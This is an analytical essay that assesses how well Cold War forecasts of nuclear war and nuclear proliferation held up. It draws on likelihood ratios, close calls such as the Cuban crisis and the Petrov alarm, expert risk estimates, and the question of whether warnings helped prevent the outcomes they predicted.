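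The public's answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In a February 2024 poll that Williams and colleagues cite, 67% of American adults thought a nuclear war very or fairly likely within ten years, up from 34% in a poll two years earlier, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their own public sample gave a median probability of 10% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The samples were different and a small nuclear war would not count as a catastrophe, but the gap is large enough that many people probably call a war "fairly likely" even when they would give it a low probability. Respondents may have done the same in Cold War polls that asked only whether they expected another world war.

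Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, brought 36 experts and skilled forecasters together in three workshops in 2024 to consider imaginary crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that it would escalate step by step, from a hundred more deaths to a nuclear alert, then to the first use of a nuclear weapon, and finally to nuclear strikes on an American state. These forecasts assume a crisis has already begun, so they don't give the probability of such a crisis or an overall probability of war.

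Kwong and colleagues found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty". The participants disagreed about how a war would escalate and whether anyone could control it after the first nuclear explosion. The researchers also cite an exercise from March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London over the following month. Their estimates ranged from one in 20 billion to one in 5,000.

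## What the absence of war says about the forecasts

Forecasters who disagree that widely cannot all be right, but the absence of a nuclear war does little to show which of them were. It counts heavily only against people who claimed to be certain of war. They were wrong, but someone who put the chance at 30% thought peace was more likely.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the absence of war favours one forecast over another. Suppose one forecaster gave a 99% chance of war within ten years, another gave 10%, and no war came. The first forecaster gave peace a 1% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the ratio is 90 to 1 in favour of the second. If the first had given war a 30% chance, the ratio would have been 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The gap between two forecasters' log scores is the natural logarithm of this ratio.

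### Forty-two years of peace

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and broke up in 1991, so the superpowers faced each other with nuclear weapons for 42 years. If each year carried the same independent risk f of nuclear war, the chance of no war in that time was (1 − f)^42.

| Annual risk | Chance of no war, 1949 to 1991 | How strongly peace favours a 0.1% risk over this one |
|---|---|---|
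| 10% | 1% | 80 to 1 |
| 2% | 43% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 96% | Even |

Anyone who put the annual risk of nuclear war at 10% or more was very probably wrong. Snow's certainty about a single decade implied an annual risk of about 37%, and at that rate the chance of 42 years without nuclear war would have been roughly one in 270 million. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (2019), applied the same test to the published estimates of annual risk. He rejected the highest, a 7% upper limit from a 2013 study of accidental war, because a constant risk of 7% would have given a 99% chance of at least one nuclear war between 1949 and 2019.

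The absence of nuclear war is much weaker evidence against the moderate forecasts. The average answers that Americans gave to psychologists in the early 1980s implied an annual risk of 1% to 1.7%, and the outcome barely distinguishes these rates from 0.1%. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was about one in two.

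The ratios show how much the outcome should change someone's opinion, but their final opinion also depends on their initial one. Someone who in 1949 thought the four risks in the table equally likely should by 1991 have given the lowest a probability of 47% and the highest less than 1%. They should still have thought it slightly more likely than not that the risk was 1% a year or more. Mueller is more confident than this that the risk was low, but the absence of war adds little support to his case.

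Counting from 1955 instead of 1949 shortens the period to 36 years. The ratio of 80 to 1 then falls to 43 to 1, while the ratio of 1.5 to 1 hardly changes.

### If the risk was not constant

The annual risk of nuclear war did vary. Martin Hellman, who has worked on nuclear risk since the 1980s, writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021.

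If the years are independent, the chance of peace over the whole period is the product of each year's chance of peace. It depends almost entirely on the total risk, however unevenly that risk is spread across the years. Suppose the risk averaged 1% a year, but was 20% in 1962 and about half a percent in each of the other years. The chance of no war in 42 years would then be 64%, compared with 66% if the risk were 1% every year.

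Independence matters more, because a forecaster may not know how high the annual risk is. Suppose a forecaster in 1949 thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and so put the risk for the first year at about 5%. A constant annual risk of 5% implies only an 11% chance of peace until 1991, but this forecaster should have put the chance at 49%, because peace was almost certain if the annual risk was 0.1%. The long peace is therefore weaker evidence against people who gave high short-term odds because they were unsure of the risk than against people who were confident that it was high and would stay high.

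The years may also be linked because governments learn. If the Cuban crisis frightened both superpowers into behaving more carefully, the quiet years that followed are poor evidence of how dangerous the world was in 1960, when Snow and Kahn made their forecasts.

### Close calls in 1962 and 1983

We can't tell from the length of the peace whether the annual risk of nuclear war was 0.1% or 1%, so people who argue about the Cold War turn to its close calls. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss has come up tails, but in some years the coin teetered on its edge first, and he thinks this shows that the coin was not heavily weighted towards tails.

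He supports the idea with the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents before its crash in July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began with the same kind of failure. An engineer could have seen the danger from the earlier burst tyres, even though there had been no fatal accidents.

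Several incidents during the Cuban crisis could have led to nuclear war. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of its crew, the captain thought that war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo armed, but another officer dissuaded him. The same day an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. About an hour later a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

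President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba, followed by an invasion. They did not know that the Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. McNamara later said that the Soviet forces would "almost surely" have used them against an American invasion.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that five American missiles were on their way. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence that it was. He distrusted the new system and thought it illogical for the United States to attack with so few missiles. The satellite's sensors had misread sunlight.

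These episodes are the best evidence for the view that the world was lucky. Vinton Cerf, who helped to design the internet, wrote of the submarine that "luck won out" in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021). On this view, war could have broken out if a different officer had been on the submarine or in the bunker.

The same episodes can support the opposite conclusion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes. He and his advisers had agreed that if a missile brought down a U-2, they would attack the site that fired it, but when this happened he held back. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, suggested that the Soviet Union strike first, but Khrushchev did not. The submarine surfaced, and Petrov doubted his screen. In each case someone who understood the stakes had a strong reason to stop, and did. The main weakness of the comparison with Concorde is that a tyre bursts without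 anyone deciding whether it should.

There is also good evidence that technical safeguards worked. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite many accidents involving warheads. This record is a better test than the absence of war because each crash or fire tested the safeguards separately.

Caution does not fully explain the absence of nuclear war. Soviet fighters tried to intercept the stray U-2 but failed to reach it, and the leaders' restraint could not prevent events that they didn't know about or control. James Scouras, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, writes that records released since the Cold War indicate that the most likely routes to nuclear use were quite different from the large, intentional attack that worried leaders at the time.

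Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter, while his national security adviser, Bundy, put it at one in a hundred. The absence of war favours Bundy's estimate only weakly, since it was 1.5 to 2 times as likely under his estimate as under Kennedy's. Hellman adds in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that estimates made during the crisis need revising, because the Americans did not yet know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or battlefield nuclear weapons.

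A long list of close calls can weaken the case for high risk. Lundgren cites Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, who listed twenty mishaps and supposed there had been about forty on both sides combined. Phillips speculated that each might have had a 1% chance of causing a war, or even 10%. At 10% each, the chance of getting through all forty without war is about 1.5%, but at 1% each it is 67%. The more close calls there were, the less dangerous the average one probably was, since none of them led to war.

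Someone who thinks only a few episodes mattered can give each a much higher chance of war. Graves counts only two, Cuba and the 1983 alarm, and thinks the chance of war in such an episode is probably between 30% and 60%. At 44%, the average in his model, the chance of avoiding war in both is 31%, so peace would have been unlikely but not extraordinary.

### Hellman's and Lundgren's estimates

Hellman estimates the annual risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1%, meaning between 0.3% and 3%. He rules out 10% as too high and 0.1% as too low, and takes the order of magnitude in between.

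He rules out a risk of 10% a year because it would make the chance of sixty years without a nuclear war less than one in 500. This is sound, but he concedes that 10% might need reconsidering if McNamara was right that the world survived by luck. That seems too generous, because the one in 500 already measures the luck required.

Hellman's lower limit of 0.1% a year is more doubtful. It would mean that deterrence could last for about a thousand years. Since there has been one crisis as serious as Cuba in 66 years, he expects about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably lead to war. That depends on how dangerous Cuba was. With Kennedy's odds, one such crisis every 66 years gives an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8%. With Bundy's, the risk is 0.015%, far below Hellman's limit, though lesser crises and false alarms would add to it. Hellman also says he informally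 asked about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed with both his limits. Their agreement shows that the limits are intuitive, but it is not independent evidence that they are right.

Lundgren's method is more elaborate. He starts with an opinion about how likely each route to war was, then uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to adjust it for what happened. For Cuba he takes the midpoint of Kennedy's and Bundy's odds, about 21%. He assumes that war would first have required a major military move, such as an invasion, and that such a move would have led to nuclear war half the time. Because neither side made one, he lowers the 21% to 11.5%. He then treats all the other Cold War crises combined as equal in danger to one more Cuba. Since these also passed without a major move, the risk falls to 7.5% for Cuba and 7.5% for the other crises combined, or 14.3%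 overall.

He weights each accident and false alarm by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. The weights add up to 100 units, and he counts one actual mistake, the Petrov alarm. From these figures he estimates a 34.9% chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War. Adding the crises brings the total to 44.3% over 44 years, or 1.3% a year.

That figure covers only the crises and mishaps that actually occurred. Lundgren's other estimate, 60.9% or 2.1% a year, also allows for others that could have occurred and for a conventional war that turned nuclear. Both estimates already account for the absence of nuclear war, so that absence is not further evidence against them.

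Lundgren's estimate of the risk of accidental war depends heavily on how the Petrov incident is classified. The estimate falls from 34.9% to 14.6% if the incident is left out, and would fall nearly as far if it were counted as an alarm that the Soviet system handled properly. Lundgren treats it as a genuine mistake by the system, because procedure required Petrov to pass the alarm on as real and he happened not to. But one could equally say that Petrov's job was to tell real alarms from false ones and that he did it correctly.

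Lundgren tests his other assumptions. Halving or doubling all of them in the optimistic direction lowers the 44.3% estimate to 7.3%, and doing so in the pessimistic direction raises it to 91.2%. He insists that this range doesn't justify believing whatever one likes, which is fair. But his model can't settle the dispute over whether the risk was low or high, because its inputs include the opinions of people on both sides. His and Hellman's figures are best read as careful estimates of the risk if the close calls were about as dangerous as they look.

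### "I was almost right"

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and found that experts disagree about how close many of them came.

Tetlock had earlier linked such disagreements to experts' existing beliefs. In a 1998 article, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses*, he reported that experts on world politics whose forecasts had failed tended to say that the predicted event had almost happened, so they had been almost right. Experts also tended to reject claims that events had nearly contradicted a theory they held. Both tendencies were strongest among those who liked simple, definite explanations.

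The 1997 forecasters fit this pattern. Tetlock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between thinking nuclear deterrence robust and thinking that the Cold War had often come close to nuclear war, which is very strong for opinion questions. This means that someone's count of close calls is poor independent support for their theory of deterrence. It doesn't prove bias, since a person might reasonably conclude that deterrence is fragile after learning about the close calls.

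Both defenders and critics of Cold War forecasts face this temptation. A defender of Snow can say that bombs nearly went off in 1962, and a critic can say that Kennedy and Khrushchev would never have let it happen. A fair scorer would have to decide what counts as a close call, and how much weight to give each one, before knowing whose forecast it will help. Scouras calls close calls a "necessary, but incomplete and uncertain, guide". They can't turn a failed forecast into a successful one, so an arming order on a submarine doesn't fulfill Snow's prediction of an explosion.

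### Survivors keep the score

A more abstract objection is that only survivors can look back. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to study the Cold War would find that no such war had happened, whether the annual risk had been 10% or 0.1%. The 42 years of peace would then be no evidence for one risk over the other.

Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is right even for extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same logic, survivors may treat their survival as evidence that the risk was low.

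The objection is much weaker if many people would have survived a war. Weighting each possible history by the share of people still alive at the end of it shows this. If P is the chance of peace and s is the share who would survive a war, the chance that a person picked from all these histories looks back on peace is P / (P + (1 − P)s). The table uses this formula to compare annual risks of 0.1% and 10%.

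| Share of humanity that a war would have killed | How strongly peace favours 0.1% over 10% |
|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 80 to 1 |
| 10% | 72 to 1 |
| 80% | 17 to 1 |
| 98% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Everyone | Even |

Lundgren uses 80% to calculate the toll of a war followed by nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sunlight and harvests fail. The 98% comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, whose claim prompted Graves's study. Most of the evidence disappears only near the bottom of the table. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) argues that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe but does not threaten human extinction.

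Forecasters often had much smaller events in mind. An accidental explosion would have proved Snow right, and a single bomb on a military base would have counted in Tetlock's 1997 survey. Either would have left billions of people alive to report it. If the risk had been high and only a selection effect hid it, survivors should expect the record since Nagasaki to include some smaller nuclear disasters, such as a one-sided strike, a limited exchange or an accidental detonation, but it includes none.

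### The 1997 forecasts with a war added

The proliferation specialists in Tetlock's 1997 survey gave nuclear war lower odds than the generalists did, and they scored better because no war came. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the two groups would have scored if there had been a war. A war before 2007 would have made the answer yes on both the 10-year and 25-year questions, while one between 2007 and 2022 would have made it yes only on the 25-year question.

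| History | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, generalists | Log score, specialists | Log score, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war, as happened | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The specialists would have scored worse than the generalists in either imagined history. An early war would have hurt their score most, because they had given it an average chance of only 5%, compared with the generalists' 13%. Tetlock and colleagues call it a logical truth that whoever was more dismissive of a disaster will look worse if it happens. They recommend the log score for forecasts of catastrophe because it penalizes confident errors more heavily.

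The specialists' better score does not show that their 5% forecast on the 10-year question was closer to the true chance of war. If each group's average is treated as one forecast, 5% was closer than 13% only if the true chance was below 9%, and nobody knows whether it was. The researchers point out that the true annual risk between 1997 and 2022 could have been 5%, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%.

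The same researchers tested the proliferation forecasts more harshly, scoring them as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired the bomb. Everyone scored much worse, but the specialists stayed ahead. The proliferation scores depend on many separate outcomes, whereas a single hypothetical war was enough to reverse the ranking on war.

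## Whether the warnings helped to prevent what they foretold

Scoring a forecast against the outcome assumes that the forecast did not affect the outcome, which is doubtful for warnings. A warning that causes people to prevent what it foretells is called a self-defeating forecast. Kennedy spoke of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 while he was seeking a test ban treaty. If his warning helped to keep the number at seven, it seems unfair to mark him wrong.

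To defend a failed forecast in this way, one has to show that people in power believed the warning, that they changed policy because of it, and that the new policy changed the outcome. If each step has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole defence has about a 34% chance. The last step is usually the hardest to show, because it depends on what would have happened under the old policy.

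### From Kennedy's warning to the sanctions laws

Belief in a forecast doesn't always lead to prevention, and a forecast that makes proliferation sound inevitable can help to bring it about. *Stopping the Bomb*, a history of American policy by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, quotes President Eisenhower's view that further proliferation was inevitable and that it was futile to try to keep nuclear secrets (discussed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues, *Roundtable XI-9*, 2019). Even in the 1960s some officials wanted to go along with the trend. *How Dangerous?*, by the historian Francis Gavin (2020), reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk was among those who suggested giving nuclear weapons to friendly countries such as India and Japan, since they would get them anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has warned of the same effect in the Middle East, where talk of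 an unavoidable chain reaction could give Iran's neighbours an excuse to start one.

Kennedy did not think proliferation was inevitable. From 1961 his administration discouraged allies from building the bomb, put electronic locks on American weapons in Europe and set up an arms control agency. Miller attributes these changes largely to Kennedy's own beliefs about proliferation and his worries about West German and Chinese weapons. This is good evidence that a forecast influenced policy, but most of the changes came before his public warning at the March 1963 press conference, which expressed a belief the government was already acting on.

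The test ban treaty of August 1963 did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. France and China refused to sign it. India signed, then tested underground in 1974, as the treaty allowed. Israel also signed, and built its bomb without any confirmed test. It is hard to name a state that the treaty stopped from building a bomb, though it may have made later agreements between the superpowers easier.

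The case for the NPT is stronger, but Miller credits the treaty mostly to China's test of October 1964. Until then, Washington had not given up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union saw as a route to a German bomb. After the test, American officials became more afraid that one new nuclear power would lead to others. In 1963 the intelligence agencies had thought a Chinese test would probably not lead India to start a weapons programme, but days after the test they reversed that judgement. President Johnson's Gilpatric Committee considered options ranging from helping allies get the bomb to taking it away from states that had it. It recommended making non-proliferation a much higher priority, and Johnson dropped the plan for the NATO force, which cleared the way for the NPT.

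Miller titled a 2014 article on this subject "Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?" The question mark is reasonable, because the government had received similar warnings before and done less about them. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, quotes a CIA memorandum from May 1957 that called it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France began making weapons by itself. The warning did not produce a general policy against proliferation. Officials acted on such forecasts only after an actual test, and the effect soon faded. President Nixon took little interest in proliferation until India's test in 1974, after which Congress passed laws threatening sanctions and the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict their sales.

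American leaders also had reasons to oppose proliferation that did not depend on any forecast of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, argues that each superpower would have lost influence if its allies had gained the bomb, so both did better by stopping everyone from getting it. Gavin adds that the United States wanted to be free to use force abroad, and even a small enemy nuclear arsenal would limit that freedom. If they are right, Washington would probably have adopted a similar policy without the alarming forecasts.

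### Why four states stopped

Sweden, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all explored or pursued a bomb and then stopped. The table gives a rough judgement, based on the historical evidence, of why each one stopped.

| State | The NPT | US guarantees or pressure | Cost and politics at home | Little wish for the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Some | Some | Strong | Increasingly |
| West Germany | Confirmed the result | Strong | Weak | Disputed |
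| South Korea | Weak by itself | Strong | Weak | No |
| Taiwan | Weak by itself | Strong | Weak | No |

Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years by 1968, according to Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*. He attributes its decision not to do so to growing public opposition, conflict with the country's plans for civilian nuclear power, American discouragement and stronger international norms against the bomb. Wennstrom, writing in The Spectator, emphasises the danger of a split in the governing Social Democratic party, the armed forces' worries about cost, and an American promise of nuclear protection. Paul Cole's study for the Stimson Center, *Atomic Bombast*, concludes that Swedish leaders decided the disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

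Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* recounts that Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, more than twenty years after it began researching the bomb. By then it had several reasons to stop besides the warnings. The warnings could have contributed through American policy and international norms, but nobody has shown that Sweden would have built the bomb without them.

West Germany depended on the United States for its defence, and American leaders worked hard to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Gavin argues that this was one purpose of "flexible response", the official strategy of defending Western Europe with more conventional forces and a wider choice of nuclear options. The strategy was meant to make American protection more convincing, so that West Germans would feel less need for their own bomb. But Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from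 West Germany's nuclear efforts between 1954 and 1969 that a guarantee may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave. The threat was believable because three presidents in a row had wanted to bring troops home from Europe to save money.

Other scholars think such threats mattered less. According to a summary by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* finds that American coercion did less to restrain allies than people assume and that their economic and technological dependence did more. In either case, the policy worked because West Germany needed the United States, but it is much less clear that it worked because of Kennedy's warning. The Soviet Union and much of Western Europe feared a German bomb for reasons dating from the Second World War and would have opposed it even if no other country had wanted one.

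South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but kept trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium until heavy American pressure made it give up in early 1976. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but still worked towards a bomb. American pressure stopped the work in the 1970s, and again in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. These two cases are the best evidence that policy changed an outcome, because both governments wanted the bomb and stopped when their protector insisted. They are also evidence that joining the treaty did not stop a determined government.

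Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains why pressure worked on Taiwan when it failed elsewhere. A threat of sanctions can stop a nuclear programme if the state depends on the United States and had not expected sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea had not expected them because both started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that we can't tell from Taiwan's behaviour what its leaders believed. They may have taken the earlier threats seriously but carried on because they expected the United States to abandon them anyway, or because they thought they could hide the work.

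Once a nuclear programme was under way, American sanctions ended it in only three of 22 cases. But states that expect sanctions to hurt may never start a programme, so the 22 cases are mostly governments that were already willing to accept sanctions. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding fines, which one cannot judge by counting tickets without also counting the drivers who slowed down. Miller finds that since the late 1970s, when the threat of sanctions became credible, states that depend on the United States have been less likely to pursue the bomb.

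The effect of the sanctions laws is difficult to separate from that of the NPT and the new export controls, which began at about the same time. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not. His evidence supports the claim that policy slowed proliferation from the late 1970s on. But Kennedy's predictions were for 1970 and 1975, before the sanctions laws took effect, so those laws cannot explain why his numbers were too high.

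### The view that few states wanted the bomb or could build it

The rival explanation is that the forecasts were wrong from the start. The Cato Institute (2022), which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that leaders who consider nuclear weapons usually find them "dangerous, costly, and likely to rile the neighbors". Mueller, who has long argued this, sees the repeated failure of predicted "tipping points" to arrive as evidence that the fear was baseless. In *Article Review 1* (2010) he also notes that China alarmed American officials more than any other potential nuclear power, yet became if anything less aggressive after it got the bomb and built far fewer weapons than it could have.

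Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, gives the most detailed version of this view in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013). He argues that nuclear weapons are useless for almost all military purposes, so a government that does without them is not making a sacrifice. He adds that building a bomb is harder than forecasters assume. He counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, in which a country's top leaders clearly committed themselves to making a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, after about seventeen years on average.

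Nuclear weapons projects slowed down even as the technology became easier to get, so technology was probably not the main obstacle. Money does not explain the slowdown either, because the states whose projects failed were richer on average when they started than the states that succeeded. Hymans blames bad management. Most early projects were in countries where scientists could run their own work, while most later ones were under rulers who interfered. Iraq, for example, spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans gives the NPT only limited credit, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began well before that.

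Hymans's evidence about ability is persuasive for Iraq and similar states, but it does not apply to Sweden, West Germany or Japan, which had capable scientists and well-run institutions and could probably have built a bomb quickly. He has to explain their restraint by saying that they did not want one. That explanation is compatible with the American guarantee having worked, because whether a state wants the bomb depends partly on whether it feels safe without it, and American protection made several of these countries feel safer.

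Gavin only partly shares the sceptics' view. He thinks the fears were exaggerated, but he argues that writers on nuclear strategy had missed what he calls American "strategies of inhibition", which included alliances, treaties, sanctions and threats of force. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019), he notes that newer research shows how far the United States went to stop friends as well as enemies from getting the bomb. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and Rodgers go further and name treaties, American commitments and penalties as reasons why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

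Kennedy's lower figure for 1975 was fifteen nuclear-armed states, but there were seven. For policy to explain the gap, it must have stopped at least eight others. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller, who credits American efforts with helping to stop Japan, Taiwan and Australia after China's test. Adding Sweden and West Germany makes five. South Korea started too late to have finished by 1975, even at the pace of the early projects. Even on the very generous assumption that American policy alone stopped all five, the total without it would have been twelve.

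To reach fifteen, one has to assume that some of these bombs would have led to others. In a 1958 estimate quoted by Fuhrmann, American analysts predicted that if France and West Germany made nuclear weapons, there would be strong pressure in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands to join them. But Coe observes that even after six states had the bomb, the United States stopped most others from getting it, which suggests that the tendency of one bomb to lead to another was fairly weak. The preventive effect of the warnings can therefore explain part of Kennedy's error, perhaps a few states, but probably not most of it.

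### Warnings of war

The defence that warnings helped to prevent what they foretold is much harder to test for war than for proliferation. Historians can study why a particular government that wanted a bomb stopped pursuing one, but for war there is only one outcome, and Gavin writes that nobody really knows why it was peace. A warning of war would also have had to influence leaders in both Moscow and Washington, or at least make one side more careful.

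The Cuban missile crisis is enough to explain the hotline between Washington and Moscow, although people had proposed such a link before the crisis. Some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive during the crisis, and the two governments agreed to set up the hotline only in June 1963, eight months later. Even if earlier warnings contributed to that decision, no one can identify a war that the hotline prevented.

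There is a stronger case that forecasts led to arms control. Yusuf finds that projections of growing Soviet strength pushed the United States towards negotiation, though they also gave it a reason to build more weapons. It is uncertain whether the resulting treaties made war less likely. Gavin suggests that the strategic arms talks of the 1970s may have angered the Soviet military and worried America's allies enough to help undermine détente, which the talks were supposed to support.

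Caution in crises may have mattered more. In *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (American Historical Review, 2012), the Columbia University historian Matthew Connelly and nine student co-authors argued that wrong predictions about nuclear war were still useful. Nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear-armed states, so American officials relied on intelligence estimates, war plans, computer simulations and role-playing exercises, which Connelly and his colleagues call "prevision".

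After 1949 American intelligence tried to identify a "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would be strong enough to launch a surprise attack. The Korean War made officials bring the date forward, and the head of the Air Force, Hoyt Vandenberg, put it eight months away, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013). He and others discussed attacking first. No Soviet attack came, and Moscow had never planned one.

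But thinking through such a war also made it less attractive. In 1953 Eisenhower had three teams of experts argue for different long-term strategies and listened to them for a day. He largely rejected preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, because he could not see what the United States would do with a ruined world after winning. In the Kennedy years, officials simulated a crisis over Berlin and found they were unwilling to go to war for the city. "It's very hard to get a war started," one of them wrote. The conclusion, as summarised by the American Historical Association (2012), which publishes the journal, is that such exercises discredited preventive war and taught policymakers not to provoke the other side.

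Connelly and colleagues have good evidence that these exercises influenced how officials thought, but it is less clear that the exercises prevented a war. Players who found it hard to start one may already have been reluctant before they played. Mueller makes a similar point in *History and Nuclear Rationality* about the leaders of the period, who had either struggled to avert the Second World War or inherited the outlook of those who did. On his view, these leaders would have been careful without any predictions of nuclear war.

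The argument is also stronger for war games than for Snow's or Russell's predictions, because an exercise can teach officials what a war would be like even if they think one unlikely. Most of the predictions that Connelly and colleagues study were secret work by government staff. These may have been useful, but that does not improve their Brier scores.

### What the alarm cost

Warnings can also cause harm, and the clearest example is the size of the American arsenal. In 1957 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. It had four, according to figures Yusuf collects. In the late 1960s analysts expected as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers, but the one system that survived, around Moscow, had about 100. Yusuf concludes that such projections gave the American security establishment a reason to build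 far more weapons than it needed for deterrence.

Some of the alarm was self-serving. The Wilson Quarterly says the Air Force's bomber command won control of the national nuclear war plan in 1960. The command then ran simulations that showed weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines, which supported the case for more bombers. The United States ended up with a huge arsenal ready to fire at short notice. If Snow was right that more weapons made an accidental explosion more likely, forecasts of a Soviet attack increased that danger.

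Alarm also encouraged governments to consider preventive war. Gavin writes that American leaders seriously considered such attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1940s, China in the 1960s and North Korea in the 1990s, though they did not carry them out. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that, in Hymans's view, was not a real proliferation threat. He argues that the attack prompted Iraq to begin its secret weapons project. He also argues that exaggerated fears of Iraq's progress helped bring about the American invasion of 2003, though the Bush administration had other motives too.

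If alarm led governments to build thousands of weapons and consider attacking their rivals, then people in power believed the warnings and changed policy because of them. Sceptics who blame the warnings for these results therefore accept two of the steps in the self-defeating forecast, though they can still deny that the policies prevented anything.

### Keeping the defence testable

The defence that a warning prevented the disaster it predicted becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters apply it to every disaster that does not happen. They can then say that the forecaster was right about the danger if war comes, and that the warning worked if it does not. Peace is equally likely whether a warning completely removed a real danger or the danger never existed, so the absence of war is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

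Other evidence can still distinguish them. Miller predicts that states dependent on the United States will be more likely to stop than states that are not. If Taiwan and South Korea had ignored American pressure as readily as North Korea did, that would have been strong evidence against his explanation. Documents from inside a government can also show whether it was trying to build a bomb and what made it stop. Miller admits that his book would have been stronger with more of them.

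The imagined alternative history should also change as little as possible about the past, an approach Hymans recommends under the name "minimal rewrite". It takes only a small change to imagine Taiwan continuing its programme, such as weaker pressure from the United States. Imagining 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s takes a much larger change, because many governments that never decided to build the bomb would have had to choose to build it.

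Forecasters can make this defence much easier to judge by writing down their conditions beforehand. Kennedy could have predicted fifteen nuclear-armed states by 1975 without a test ban and ten with one, and specified whether a treaty that allowed underground tests would count as a ban. The actual number, seven, would then have shown that his forecast with a ban was too high if the treaty counted, or that his forecast without one was too high if it didn't. The other forecast would have remained untested. Neither he nor his critics could have chosen between these readings after 1975.

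A forecaster who expects people to act on a warning should account for that in the overall probability. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 80% if governments do nothing and 20% if they act, and there is a 70% chance that they will act. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. The forecaster could reasonably warn the public of an 80% chance of disaster "if governments do nothing". Without that condition, the forecast should be 38%, and a forecaster who said 80% was overconfident even if the warning helped to prevent the disaster.

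## The argument that forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve the same distrust

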